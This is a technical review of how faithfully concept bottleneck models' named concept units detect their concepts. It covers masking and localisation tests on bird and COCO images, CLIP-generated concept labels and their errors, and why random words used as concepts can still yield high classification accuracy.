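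The black patches might have caused that value simply by being unnatural, since a photograph with a large black hole is unlike anything in the training set and might disturb every unit, grounded or not. Raman and colleagues therefore repeated the CUB test with patches of the average training colour and found the same pattern, but this is only partly reassuring because those patches are hardly more natural. A better reply is that the relevant and irrelevant masks are about equally strange. If a unit depended mainly on the tail, covering the tail should remove the unit's evidence as well as disturb it, and so have a larger effect than covering the belly. On CUB, the extra effect of covering the relevant part averaged 0.006.

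Even so, a small effect from covering the tail does not prove that the unit does not use it. The unit might use the tail when it is visible and the rest of the bird when a black patch hides it. Raman and colleagues varied the size of the patch over the tail, up to 30% of the image's width, and found that confident scores for tail colour and shape barely changed. They suggest that the models learned to use the chest because branches and other objects hide the tail in some of the CUB photographs.

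Using context in this way is legitimate for inferring the probable colour of a hidden tail. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to describe a visible tail. Irrelevant masking helps test whether a unit uses the head only when the tail is hidden, because such a unit should hardly react when a patch covers the head and leaves the tail visible. The standard CBM's units reacted to irrelevant masks almost as much as to relevant ones, so using context as a fallback can't fully explain their behaviour.

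Replacing a part gives clearer evidence than covering it, because a classifier may infer a covered part from the surrounding context. Bader and colleagues altered birds in images, and the results indicated that units rely partly on the named attribute, which the masking values alone would not have shown.

The results are better on COCO, where covering the object itself moved the standard CBM's scores about one and a half times as much as covering another object. One likely reason is that COCO's labels vary from picture to picture (a bowl can appear with or without a spoon), whereas CUB's standard labels are the same for every bird of a species. The masks may also have contributed, because the boxes used on COCO cover a whole object, while a patch around the centre of a bird's tail can miss the tip.

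The low values for the newer models are harder to interpret. Raman and colleagues say that the gap between relevant and irrelevant masking on COCO is larger for the probabilistic CBM than for the standard one. This is true of the ratio, which is about 3 for the probabilistic CBM and 1.5 for the standard one, but the difference is smaller, at 0.016 against 0.049. Covering the object changed the probabilistic CBM's score by only 0.024 on average. A low value for irrelevant masking means little unless the value for relevant masking is clearly higher, since a unit that always gave the same score would have zero for both.

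### When leakage and masking disagree

For the artificial images, Raman and colleagues report all three values side by side:

| Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

The standard CBM has the worst possible locality leakage, because an adversary can move its scores from one extreme to the other, but its masking results are close to ideal. The relevant value of 0.500 is what any accurate and fully confident unit should get on these images. Suppose a "square" unit outputs 1 for a square and 0 for a triangle. Once a mask covers the shape, nothing in the picture indicates what was there, so the unit outputs some value *a* that can't depend on the hidden shape. The score therefore changes by 1 − *a* for a square and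 by *a* for a triangle. If squares and triangles are equally common, the average change is 0.5, whatever *a* is. The irrelevant value of 0.052 shows that covering a different shape had little effect.

The standard CBM is the worst of the three models on locality leakage but the best on masking. Raman and colleagues recommend models such as the CEM and the probabilistic CBM partly because they have lower locality leakage. But covering an unrelated shape changed these two models' scores nearly as much as covering the right one. According to the table's caption, Raman and colleagues did not evaluate masking on the artificial images, yet the table contains values for it, so these figures may be unreliable.

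If the figures are right, the two results are compatible. Locality leakage measures the worst change among all possible images, while masking measures the effect of one fixed change. The unit with 1,000 tiny background weights has high leakage but would hardly respond to a black patch over a few of those pixels. Masking is the more relevant test of whether the "black tail" unit relies on the tail in ordinary photographs, while leakage shows whether someone could manipulate the score from elsewhere in the picture.

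### Presence and location of the top-ranked concept

A CBM's explanation usually lists the few concepts that contributed most to the class. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) checked whether those concepts are in the image and, if so, whether the model finds them in the right place. They rebuilt a post-hoc CBM for CUB on a frozen ResNet-18, a convolutional network, using 100 positive and 100 negative images per concept. It classified 59.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 75.4% for the same network without a bottleneck.

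For each image, they multiplied a concept's score by its weight for the predicted class and ranked the concepts by the product. Their concept existence metric is the share of the top-ranked concepts that CUB's labels list as present. They also computed it with the score alone and the weight alone. For the correctly classified images, the results were:

| Ranking by | Top concept present | Top three present | Top five present |
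|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × score | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Weight alone | 48.5% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| Score alone | 85.4% | 82.1% | 80.7% |

Aysel and colleagues emphasise the first row because the product is the amount a concept adds to the class total. For nearly half of the correctly classified birds, the concept with the largest contribution was absent. In their first example, the top concept for an American redstart with a plainly black throat was "white throat".

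However, a concept that is absent from the image can rank high even when its unit is right. Suppose the "white throat" unit gives the redstart a score of −1.2, and the weight of that concept for the species is −0.8. The product is +0.96, so the absence of a white throat correctly counts in favour of the class. If "black throat" has a score of 1.1 and a weight of 0.7, it adds only 0.77 and ranks lower. A list that prints "white throat" without the sign of its score makes a correct unit look wrong.

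The published figures confirm that this model has both negative scores and negative weights. Aysel and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each concept's weights and average scores across the species with the true labels. The labels lie between 0 and 1, so the similarity can be negative only if some of the weights or scores are negative. For "grey wing", the similarity was −0.13 for the weights and −0.25 for the scores. The examples also fit this explanation. The redstart's list includes "black throat", which is right, but also "white throat", "white back" and "mainly white", which are wrong for a mostly black bird. A brown pelican's list includes "shorter-than-head bill", and the lack of a short bill is a good reason to call a bird a pelican.

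Aysel and colleagues do not separate these cases, so the 55.4% can't be used as a rate of correct detection. The sign of a score is also an imperfect guide to whether a concept is present. A post-hoc CBM's score leaves out the offset of the boundary between positive and negative examples, so that boundary may not fall at zero.

Ranking by score alone mostly avoids the problem, since the highest of 112 scores is almost certainly positive. Under this ranking, the top concept was present in 85.4% of cases. But this figure may overstate how well the units detect their concepts, because scores from separately fitted directions aren't on the same scale, and the same widespread concept could rank first for many species. "Black eye", which most birds have, had by far the closest match between its average scores and the labels, with a similarity of 0.82.

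The concept location metric measures where in an image the evidence for a concept lies. A ResNet-18 ends in a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid over the image, and averages each map to a single number before computing the concept scores. Aysel and colleagues skipped the averaging and added up the maps, weighted by the concept's direction, to get a heatmap for the concept. The heatmap's average equals the concept's score up to a constant factor, so unlike a gradient map, it shows exactly how much each grid cell contributed. But as in the test by Huang and colleagues, a cell's content can come from a wider area of the image than the cell covers.

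They then enlarged the heatmap to the size of the image and checked whether the centre of the concept's body part fell within the most active area. Of the 112 concepts, 89 belong to one of twelve body parts. The others, such as overall size, drop out. For the single top-ranked concept, the part's centre fell within the area this often:

| Area examined | Ranking by weight × score | Ranking by score alone | Area placed at random |
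|---|---|---|---|
| Most active twelfth of the image | 13.3% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Most active quarter | 33.4% | 39.2% | 25.0% |
| Most active half | 59.0% | 54.5% | 50.0% |

Negative scores distort this metric too. When a score is negative, the cells that pull it down have the lowest values in the heatmap, but the metric uses the highest. For a top-ranked concept with a negative score and a negative weight, the metric therefore uses the part of the picture that contributed least to the result. Ranking by score alone also largely avoids this error, but localisation was hardly any better. The finding of poor localisation is therefore more secure than the finding about absent concepts.

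A random area is also easy to beat because it can fall on the sky. If the bird fills a third of the picture, an area a twelfth the size of the picture, placed at random on the bird, would contain the centre of a given part about 25% of the time. The most active half of the picture could cover the whole bird and include every part. The measured values of 14.9% and 54.5% suggest that the heatmaps often fail to pick out even the bird, let alone the throat or tail. For example, one map for "grey leg" covers a nuthatch's whole body, and one for "blue crown" highlights an area around the leg.

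Aysel and colleagues call their metrics sanity checks and acknowledge that the positions are a best guess and that the heatmaps may not capture a concept's location correctly. They also expect a traditional CBM trained on per-image labels to do better. No one has tested exactly that, but the benchmark of Huang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. The post-hoc CBM located its concepts better than the standard CBM on seven of the eight networks, although the standard CBM had been trained on species-level rather than per-image labels.

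What a heatmap shows about a concept unit depends on the region it is compared with. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) compares heatmaps with the outline of the whole bird and reports that those for concepts that fit the species, such as a blue-gray body for an indigo bunting, consistently fall on the bird. A "black tail" unit that responds to the head would pass that test. Tests against individual parts are harder, but models can do well on them. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026), a model trained without part positions pointed to the correct part 8.0% of the time, compared with 70.4% for one trained on all the recorded positions.

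## Concept labels supplied by vision-language models

Because human concept labels are scarce, many CBMs learn from a vision-language model instead. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 concept-based systems that rely on such a model, 28 of which use CLIP. Whether a concept unit's name is accurate then depends on how well CLIP's score for a phrase tracks what the phrase describes.

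### Building a label-free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues started with the class names and asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the features included orange fins and a small mouth. For CUB, they asked only for features.

Filters then remove phrases from the list if they are longer than 30 characters or too close in meaning to another phrase or a class name. The comparison with class names prevents the model from explaining a cat by the concept "a cat". Another filter is meant to remove concepts that don't occur in the training images. It averages CLIP's five highest scores for a phrase across the dataset and deletes the phrase if the average is below a cut-off (0.26 for CUB).

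CLIP next scores every training image against every remaining phrase. A linear layer on top of a frozen image network learns to reproduce these scores from the network's features, with one output per phrase. The method then drops outputs that reproduce CLIP's scores poorly on validation images, along with their phrases. Finally, a sparse linear classifier learns to predict the class from the remaining outputs, using 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

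On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of animals and vehicles, the filters cut the list from 177 phrases to 142. The filter for absent concepts deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the dataset includes horses and deer. The last filter deleted "a wheel", although the dataset includes cars and trucks. CLIP's scores for these phrases were too low or too hard to reproduce, but that doesn't mean the concepts were absent from the images.

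The filters also let through concepts that no photograph can show. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in the label-free CBM's filtered concept list for CUB. A phrase passes if CLIP gives it high scores on a few images and the linear layer can reproduce the pattern of scores. CLIP presumably scores some birds higher than others for "loud, rasping voice", perhaps because web captions describe them that way, and a unit can learn to pick out those birds.

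### What the training objective rewards

For one phrase, let *p* be the list of CLIP's scores on all the training images and *q* the list of the unit's activations on the same images. Training shifts and rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written $\bar p$ and $\bar q$, and cubes every entry. It then maximises the cosine similarity between the results:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p, q) = \frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot \bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q^{\,3}\rVert\;\lVert \bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

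The value is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exactly the same way. The last filter deletes concepts with a similarity below 0.45.

Nothing in this formula refers to whether the concept is in the picture. Suppose there are four photographs, and CLIP's score for "a black tail" happens to depend only on the bird's head:

| Photograph | CLIP's score | Unit that responds to heads | Unit that responds to tails |
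|---|---|---|---|
| Black head, black tail | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Black head, white tail | 0.30 | 1 | −1 |
| White head, black tail | 0.20 | −1 | 1 |
| White head, white tail | 0.20 | −1 | −1 |

After rescaling, CLIP's scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The head unit has a similarity of 1. The tail unit, which is correct on every photograph, has a similarity of (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, so the filter would delete it. The example is extreme, but it shows that both training and the final check measure agreement with CLIP.

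Cubing makes the objective depend mostly on the images with extreme scores. An image that both the unit and CLIP score three standard deviations above average adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the numerator, whereas an image they both score one standard deviation above average adds 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct names are known. With ImageNet validation images, the measure picked the right name for 87.4% of the neurons, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity without the cube. But those neurons represent whole objects, which CLIP recognises much better than the colour of a tail.

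They also asked crowdworkers to judge the 4,505 units in their ImageNet model. For each unit, three workers saw the ten validation images with the highest activations and rated whether the unit's name described them. The workers agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of the ratings, compared with 65.2% for neurons of the ordinary network, which a related CLIP-based method had named. Four of the researchers repeated the test on a sample without knowing which model each unit came from. They gave lower ratings but also preferred the label-free units.

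This is evidence that the names fit the images that activate a unit most strongly, which the cubed objective weights most heavily. It provides little evidence about the other images. It also doesn't test grounding, since a "black tail" unit that responded to crows would pass by producing ten pictures of black-tailed birds. One of the model's errors shows a unit failing on a less typical image. The "hat" unit had an activation of 2.70 on a picture of a strainer, and the model predicted "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. Manually setting the activation to zero corrected the prediction.

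The underlying image network may not start with CLIP's faults. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training another network on CLIP's scores can transfer CLIP's biases to it, such as a tendency to be misled by words written in the picture.

### CLIP's scores against human labels

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's concept scores with human labels on three image datasets and trained a linear classifier on the same scores to predict the class. On CUB, with all 312 attributes, the classifier identified 75.8% of the birds correctly, but concept accuracy was only 24.4%. On AwA2, which has animal photographs and 85 attributes, the figures were 90.1% and 49.0%. On RIVAL, which has 18 easier attributes, they were 95.6%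 and 58.9%.

The concept accuracies are hard to interpret, since a model that always answered "absent" would score far above 24% on CUB. CLIP outputs a similarity score rather than a yes or no, and Selvaraj and colleagues do not say how they converted it. A poor cut-off could account for much of the low accuracy even if CLIP ranked the images well, so the results don't mean that CLIP is wrong about three-quarters of the concepts.

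The individual examples are more informative because they depend only on which concepts score highest for a picture. The top concepts for a mostly yellow bird were yellow throat, yellow upper tail, yellow bill and yellow under tail. Those for a red bird included red eye and red wing. Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that CLIP tends to assign the bird's main colour to all its parts. *CE-FAM* (2025) likewise reports that prominent features of an image influence CLIP's scores and make finer concepts hard to predict.

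A "yellow bill" unit trained on such scores would learn to detect yellow birds. This mistake has the same cause in every photograph, so it doesn't average out as a crowdworker's occasional slips would.

The problem seems to lie more in how CLIP matches images to phrases than in what its image encoder captures. When Selvaraj and colleagues trained a linear layer on the encoder's features, using nine labelled examples per species, concept accuracy on CUB rose to 63.5%. But some of this gain may come from recognising the species, because their training also rewarded similar concept scores for birds of the same species.

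### Concepts that are not in the picture

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested more directly whether CLIP's score depends on the concept being visible. They chose a class that usually has some concept, such as tiger cats and "tail", and an unrelated class without it, such as gondolas. They then compared CLIP's average score for the concept on three sets of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the other class. They did this for ten such combinations on CUB, ten on ImageNet and nine on MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments with labelled architectural features. The averages were:

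| Data | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

On CUB, CLIP's average score was 0.03 points lower when the concept was visible, while changing the class lowered it by almost 3 points. So CLIP's score for "tail" on a picture of a cat seems to depend much more on the cat than on the tail. The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since a gondola differs from a cat in every respect, but the tiny effect of visibility doesn't depend on the choice of other class.

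The reported failure rate is 40% on MonumAI and ImageNet and 50% on CUB. A failure means that the set of images without the concept had a higher average score than the set with it, so the rate isn't the share of single images on which CLIP is wrong. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a better measure for single images. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Within the usual class, CLIP's raw score had an AUC of 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB.

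Two features of the design could have hidden a real effect. CUB has no outlines of the parts, so the study used an object detector to determine which concepts were visible, and any part it missed would count as absent. Kazmierczak and colleagues also note that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. Detector errors can't explain the results on the other two collections, which have their own annotations, but the close-ups might partly explain them.

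If CLIP's scores mainly reflect the kind of object, they have the same weakness as the majority vote on CUB, and a "black tail" unit can learn to reproduce them by recognising crows. This fits the masking results for the label-free CBM on CUB, where covering the named part changed the scores no more than covering another part.

### Concept accuracy and concept quality

The studies so far examined CLIP's scores, while Debole and colleagues examined the units that result from training on labels from several models. They gave every CBM the same expert list of concepts, so that a bad list could not explain bad units. They used three datasets. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with a coloured object, and the task is to detect a red pill shape. CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes. The third dataset was CUB, with 112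 concepts.

They first compared the supplied labels with the expert labels. Precision is the share of concepts marked present that really are present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model marked:

| Source of labels | Shapes3d (precision / recall) | CelebA (precision / recall) | CUB (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
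| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Agreement varies greatly with the task. Results are poor on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are simple colours, shapes and sizes. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial scenes are too unlike the images the models were trained on.

A model can reach good agreement without detecting the concept in the picture. The question put to LLaVA began by stating the image's class, so for a bird, LLaVA could answer from learned facts about the species, which is also what CUB's usual labels describe. For a celebrity, the question revealed the gender, which LLaVA could use to predict whether the person wore lipstick.

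For the trained units, Debole and colleagues measured concept accuracy by AUC and three aspects of what they call concept quality. Their leakage measure sorts the *k* concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to *k*, it trains one classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the units' scores for them. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score for the class minus the first's. The measure is

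$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{GT}(\ell),$$

where $F_1^{GT}(\ell)$ is the F1 score of the classifier that uses the true values. If ten weakly related attributes predict gender with an F1 of 0.55 from their true values and 0.85 from the units' scores, the gap is 0.30, and the scores must contain something beyond the attributes. Dividing by *Z*, the largest average gap possible, puts the result between 0 and 1.

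Disentanglement measures whether each unit carries information about only one concept. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicts the true concepts from all the units' scores. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of unit *i*'s usefulness that goes to predicting concept *j*. The unit's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

This measure equals 1 if the unit helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. With four concepts, a unit that is equally useful for predicting two of them and useless for the others gets 0.5. Since real concepts are often correlated, a third measure, the oracle impurity score, compares how useful the units are for predicting each concept with how useful the true concept values are. A score of 0 means the units have no correlations beyond those in the data.

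The standard CBM, trained on expert labels, and the label-free CBM compared as follows:

| Data | Model | F1 for the class | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Standard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3d | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CelebA | Standard | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
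| CUB | Standard | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The label-free CBM nearly matched or beat the standard CBM at predicting the class on all three collections, although its concept scores were much less accurate. Checking only the classifier's performance would therefore have missed the errors in the concept scores.

The concept AUCs are oddly low, though. As an area under the ROC curve, 0.25 would mean that the units usually rank images without a concept above images with it, and it is hard to see why CLIP's scores would be wrong so consistently. The values may instead be areas under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing gives the share of positive images rather than 0.5. In that case, the gap between the two models would still be large, but the values shouldn't be compared with those of Kazmierczak and colleagues.

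Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but their figures support this only for leakage. Across all fifteen combinations of model and dataset, concept AUC has a correlation of about −0.15 with leakage and about 0.97 with disentanglement. They acknowledge the relationship with disentanglement when discussing their results. Class accuracy is a much poorer guide to the concepts, since its correlation with concept AUC is only about 0.30. All these correlations are rough because they pool three very different tasks.

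A model can also have low leakage and still have poor units. On CUB, the label-free CBM had almost no leakage, yet its units were the least accurate and least disentangled in the table. CUB's usual labels follow the species, so the true values already predict the species well and the units' scores can do little better. On CelebA, the CBM trained on LLaVA's answers had a leakage of 0.99, the highest of any model, probably in part because the question's wording stated the gender.

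### A drake among musicians

A concept name can also be wrong before any image is used. Sammani and colleagues built a CBM without CLIP, using a text encoder that gives related words similar vectors. They trained a small network to map each image's features close to the vector for its class name. A concept's score is the similarity between the mapped image and the vector for the concept's word. Its weight for a class is the similarity between that word and the class name, so the weights don't depend on any images.

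The supplement to *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the model linked the class "drake", the male duck, to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder placed "drake" near the musician of that name. Similarly, the top concepts for "african grey", a parrot, included "ethiopian", "tanzania" and "purple". The image network may have recognised both birds correctly, but once it maps a photograph of a duck close to the word "drake", the photograph also has a high similarity to the words near "drake".

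The supplement gives several reasons not to make too much of this. "Duck" was still among the top concepts, the problem was much smaller with the label-free CBM's list for ImageNet than with the 20,000 common English words used here, and the wrong concepts contributed about 0.01% of the total score. That low percentage is not very reassuring, because with 20,000 words the average word contributes only 0.005%. Almost every word, including the wrong ones, has little effect on the prediction, but a reader sees only the few at the top.

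The label-free CBM avoids part of the problem because it learns its weights from images and their classes. Its concept phrases still pass through CLIP's text encoder, and according to the supplement, CLIP-based CBMs make similar mistakes.

### When the labels are worth having

The strongest argument for these labels is that there is often no alternative for large image collections. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts and more than a million training images, so labelling every pair by hand would take over 4.5 billion judgements. CLIP supplied them as part of a training run that took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor, and changing the list of concepts requires only another run. The resulting model classified 72.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no earlier concept bottleneck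 model on that scale.

Human labels also contain errors, as CUB shows, so CLIP's labels must be correct in some of the cases where the two differ.

Vision-language models label concepts less reliably in specialised subjects. Oikarinen and colleagues say that their method works best where CLIP performs well, and recommend using human labels for medical images when they exist. In Selvaraj and colleagues' results on white blood cells, even a vision-language model made for pathology identified the cells' attributes with 42.6% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a classifier trained on human labels.

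A small number of human labels can make up much of the difference. On CUB, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that annotating less than 1% of the training concepts improved the concept F1 score by about 31.8% over using CLIP's scores alone. With 7% of the training images annotated, the score was about 3 percentage points from that of a comparison model trained on all the labels.

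## Why random words can match real concepts in accuracy

The label-free CBM classified birds well despite its inaccurate concept scores. Several research groups have tested how much class accuracy depends on the concepts. They gave bottlenecks concepts unrelated to the images, such as random English words, meaningless strings of letters or the vocabulary of Roman law, and measured how much accuracy the models lost. With enough concept units, the loss was often small.

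### Swapping the concept list

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for concept lists short enough for people to read. An earlier system, LaBo, used 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB. Yan and colleagues' bottleneck uses CLIP to turn the image and each phrase into vectors of 512 numbers. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is the concept score, and a linear layer predicts the species from these scores.

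In a control experiment, researchers replaced GPT-3's phrases about the birds with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the whole English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate on CUB with random words as with GPT-3's descriptions. Halving the number of random phrases to 256 reduced accuracy only a little, but with 64 it dropped sharply.

A second control used phrases with nearly the same meaning, made by putting one to three random colours in front of "wings". These did better than random words when the list was short and worse when it was long. A phrase such as "red wings" at least describes a bird, which helps when there are few phrases. Long lists do worse because the phrases about wing colour all measure nearly the same thing, whereas unrelated phrases each measure something slightly different about the image.

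The effect also occurs with vectors other than CLIP's text vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that Midavaine, Go and colleagues also got high class accuracy from random concept directions when they reproduced the original post-hoc CBM in *On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).

A random sample of English words may include a few that describe birds. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* by generating 2,500 strings of five to fourteen random letters, such as "yeoxs" and "hboxpfschan". They also made a list of nouns, verbs and adjectives from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, including "mancipatio", "magistrate" and "emperors", and removed near-duplicates. They don't give the size of this second list.

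The model followed the label-free design, with a frozen ResNet-50 as the image network and a vision-language model called SAIL in place of CLIP. It classified images from ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Concepts | Number of concepts | Accuracy on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 phrases about the classes | 4,751 | 88.0% |
| Random strings of letters | 2,500 | above 85% |
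| Words about Roman law | not given | above 85% |
| None (linear probe on the same network) | 0 | 91.3% |

Tapli and colleagues illustrate the result with an image whose listed concepts are "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". They recommend that CBM researchers routinely compare relevant with irrelevant concept lists, because earlier evaluations had not done so systematically.

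*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports a better-known result with random words, but for a different kind of classifier. Its method, WaffleCLIP, matches the accuracy of an earlier method, DCLIP, without using a language model. DCLIP adds descriptions from a language model to the class name, as in "a bee with black and yellow body", and chooses the class whose prompts best fit the image. WaffleCLIP replaces the descriptions with random words but keeps the class name, so CLIP can still recognise the bee from the word "bee". This is evidence that the descriptions contribute little, but it doesn't explain how a bottleneck can classify images when none of its text mentions the class.

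### Two linear layers make one

For the bottlenecks, most of the explanation is simple algebra. Let *a* be the list of features that the frozen network computes for an image. A linear concept layer multiplies the features by a matrix $W_c$ to get the concept scores, and a linear label predictor multiplies those by a matrix $W_f$ to get the class scores. Leaving out constants,

$$s = W_f\,(W_c\,a) = (W_f W_c)\,a = W a.$$

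The product $W$ is a single matrix applied directly to the features, as in a linear probe. The concept layer affects accuracy only by limiting which matrices $W$ the model can produce.

Suppose the network has just two features, and the linear probe's score for some species is $a_1 - a_2$. The bottleneck instead gets two units with arbitrary weights:

$$u_1 = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad u_2 = a_1 + 3a_2.$$

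The label predictor can give them weights of 0.8 and −0.6, so that

$$0.8u_1 - 0.6u_2 = (1.6 - 0.6)\,a_1 + (0.8 - 1.8)\,a_2 = a_1 - a_2.$$

This equals the probe's score for every image. If a photograph has $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, then $u_1 = 7$ and $u_2 = 6$, and the class score is 5.6 − 3.6 = 2, the same as 3 − 1. If the two units were named "mancipatio" and "yeoxs", the explanation of the prediction would be that "mancipatio" added 5.6 to the species' score and "yeoxs" subtracted 3.6. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader learns nothing about the bird from the names.

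Recovering a classifier this way requires enough units. With $u_1$ alone, the model can produce only multiples of $2a_1 + a_2$, none of which equals $a_1 - a_2$. In general, recovering every possible linear classifier takes as many independent units as there are features. The label predictor must also be able to combine all of them with any weights. If training limited it to one unit per class, having both $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the bottleneck wouldn't help.

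Yan and colleagues suggest that random words work because their CLIP vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Right angles aren't necessary, since the directions of $u_1$ and $u_2$ are only 45 degrees apart and the recovery is still exact. But when the directions are almost the same, recovering a score can require large weights, which magnify small errors. If $v_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $v_2 = a_1 + 1.1a_2$, for example, the score $a_1 - a_2$ equals $21v_1 - 20v_2$, and errors of +0.1 in $v_1$ and −0.1 in $v_2$ would shift it by 4.1. Training also usually penalises such large weights. This may be why hundreds of variations on "red wings" do worse than hundreds of unrelated words.

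When a linear CBM has fewer concept units than features, the choice of concepts restricts the classifier, as Yan and colleagues found with 64 phrases. Tapli and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a linear CBM ignores its concept layer entirely and behaves the same whatever the concepts are. Even if every row of $W_c$ detected its named concept perfectly, $W_f W_c$ would still be a single matrix. In the label-free design, $W_c$ is fixed before training of the label predictor begins, so a "black tail" unit gives a photograph the same score whatever the label predictor later does with it. The collapse of two layers into one therefore explains the accuracy of random strings, but it doesn't show whether the "black tail" score is right.

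The linear CBM with GPT-3 phrases was about three points less accurate than the linear probe, mostly because of how its label predictor was trained rather than because the concept layer lost information. When Tapli and colleagues trained the label predictor to match both the probe's outputs and the correct classes, a technique known as distillation, accuracy rose from 87.96% to 90.37%. Distillation changes only how the label predictor learns, so the concept scores must already have contained the information behind this gain.

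### How many random units it takes

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how the error shrinks as the number of random units grows. Their theorem concerns a network with *d* features and a class score of the form $w \cdot a + b$. The bottleneck has *k* units whose weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For each draw, the label predictor uses the weights that best imitate the original score. Let *E*(*k*) be the mean squared difference between the two scores, averaged over all draws. Then

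$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

The proof relies mostly on symmetry. The label predictor can reproduce only the part of *w* that lies in the space spanned by the random units. Because the units point in random directions, with none favoured, that space contains on average *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. The features' greatest variance limits the error caused by missing the remaining 1 − *k*/*d*.

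In the two-feature example, if the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the class score $a_1 - a_2$ has a variance of 2. The best imitation of the score has a mean squared error of 1.8 using only $u_1$ and 1.6 using only $u_2$. Both errors are higher than the average over all random directions, which is 1, as the formula gives for *k* = 1 and *d* = 2. With both units, the error is zero.

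The theorem roughly fits the results of Yan and colleagues. For 512 features, the bound is zero with 512 units, half its maximum with 256, and 87.5% of its maximum with 64. But the bound applies to normally distributed random weights, whereas CLIP's vectors for random words have some structure. It also concerns errors in the class scores, which don't always change the prediction. If a bird's correct species leads the next one by 5 points, an error of 2 points in each score leaves the prediction the same. This may explain why accuracy with 256 random phrases was nearly as good as with 512, even though the bound is much higher.

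Tapli and colleagues' experiment used 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50. However, the random units learned to reproduce SAIL's scores for these strings, and SAIL computes all of its scores from one image vector. The number of independent units can't exceed the length of that vector, so the recovery may not have been exact.

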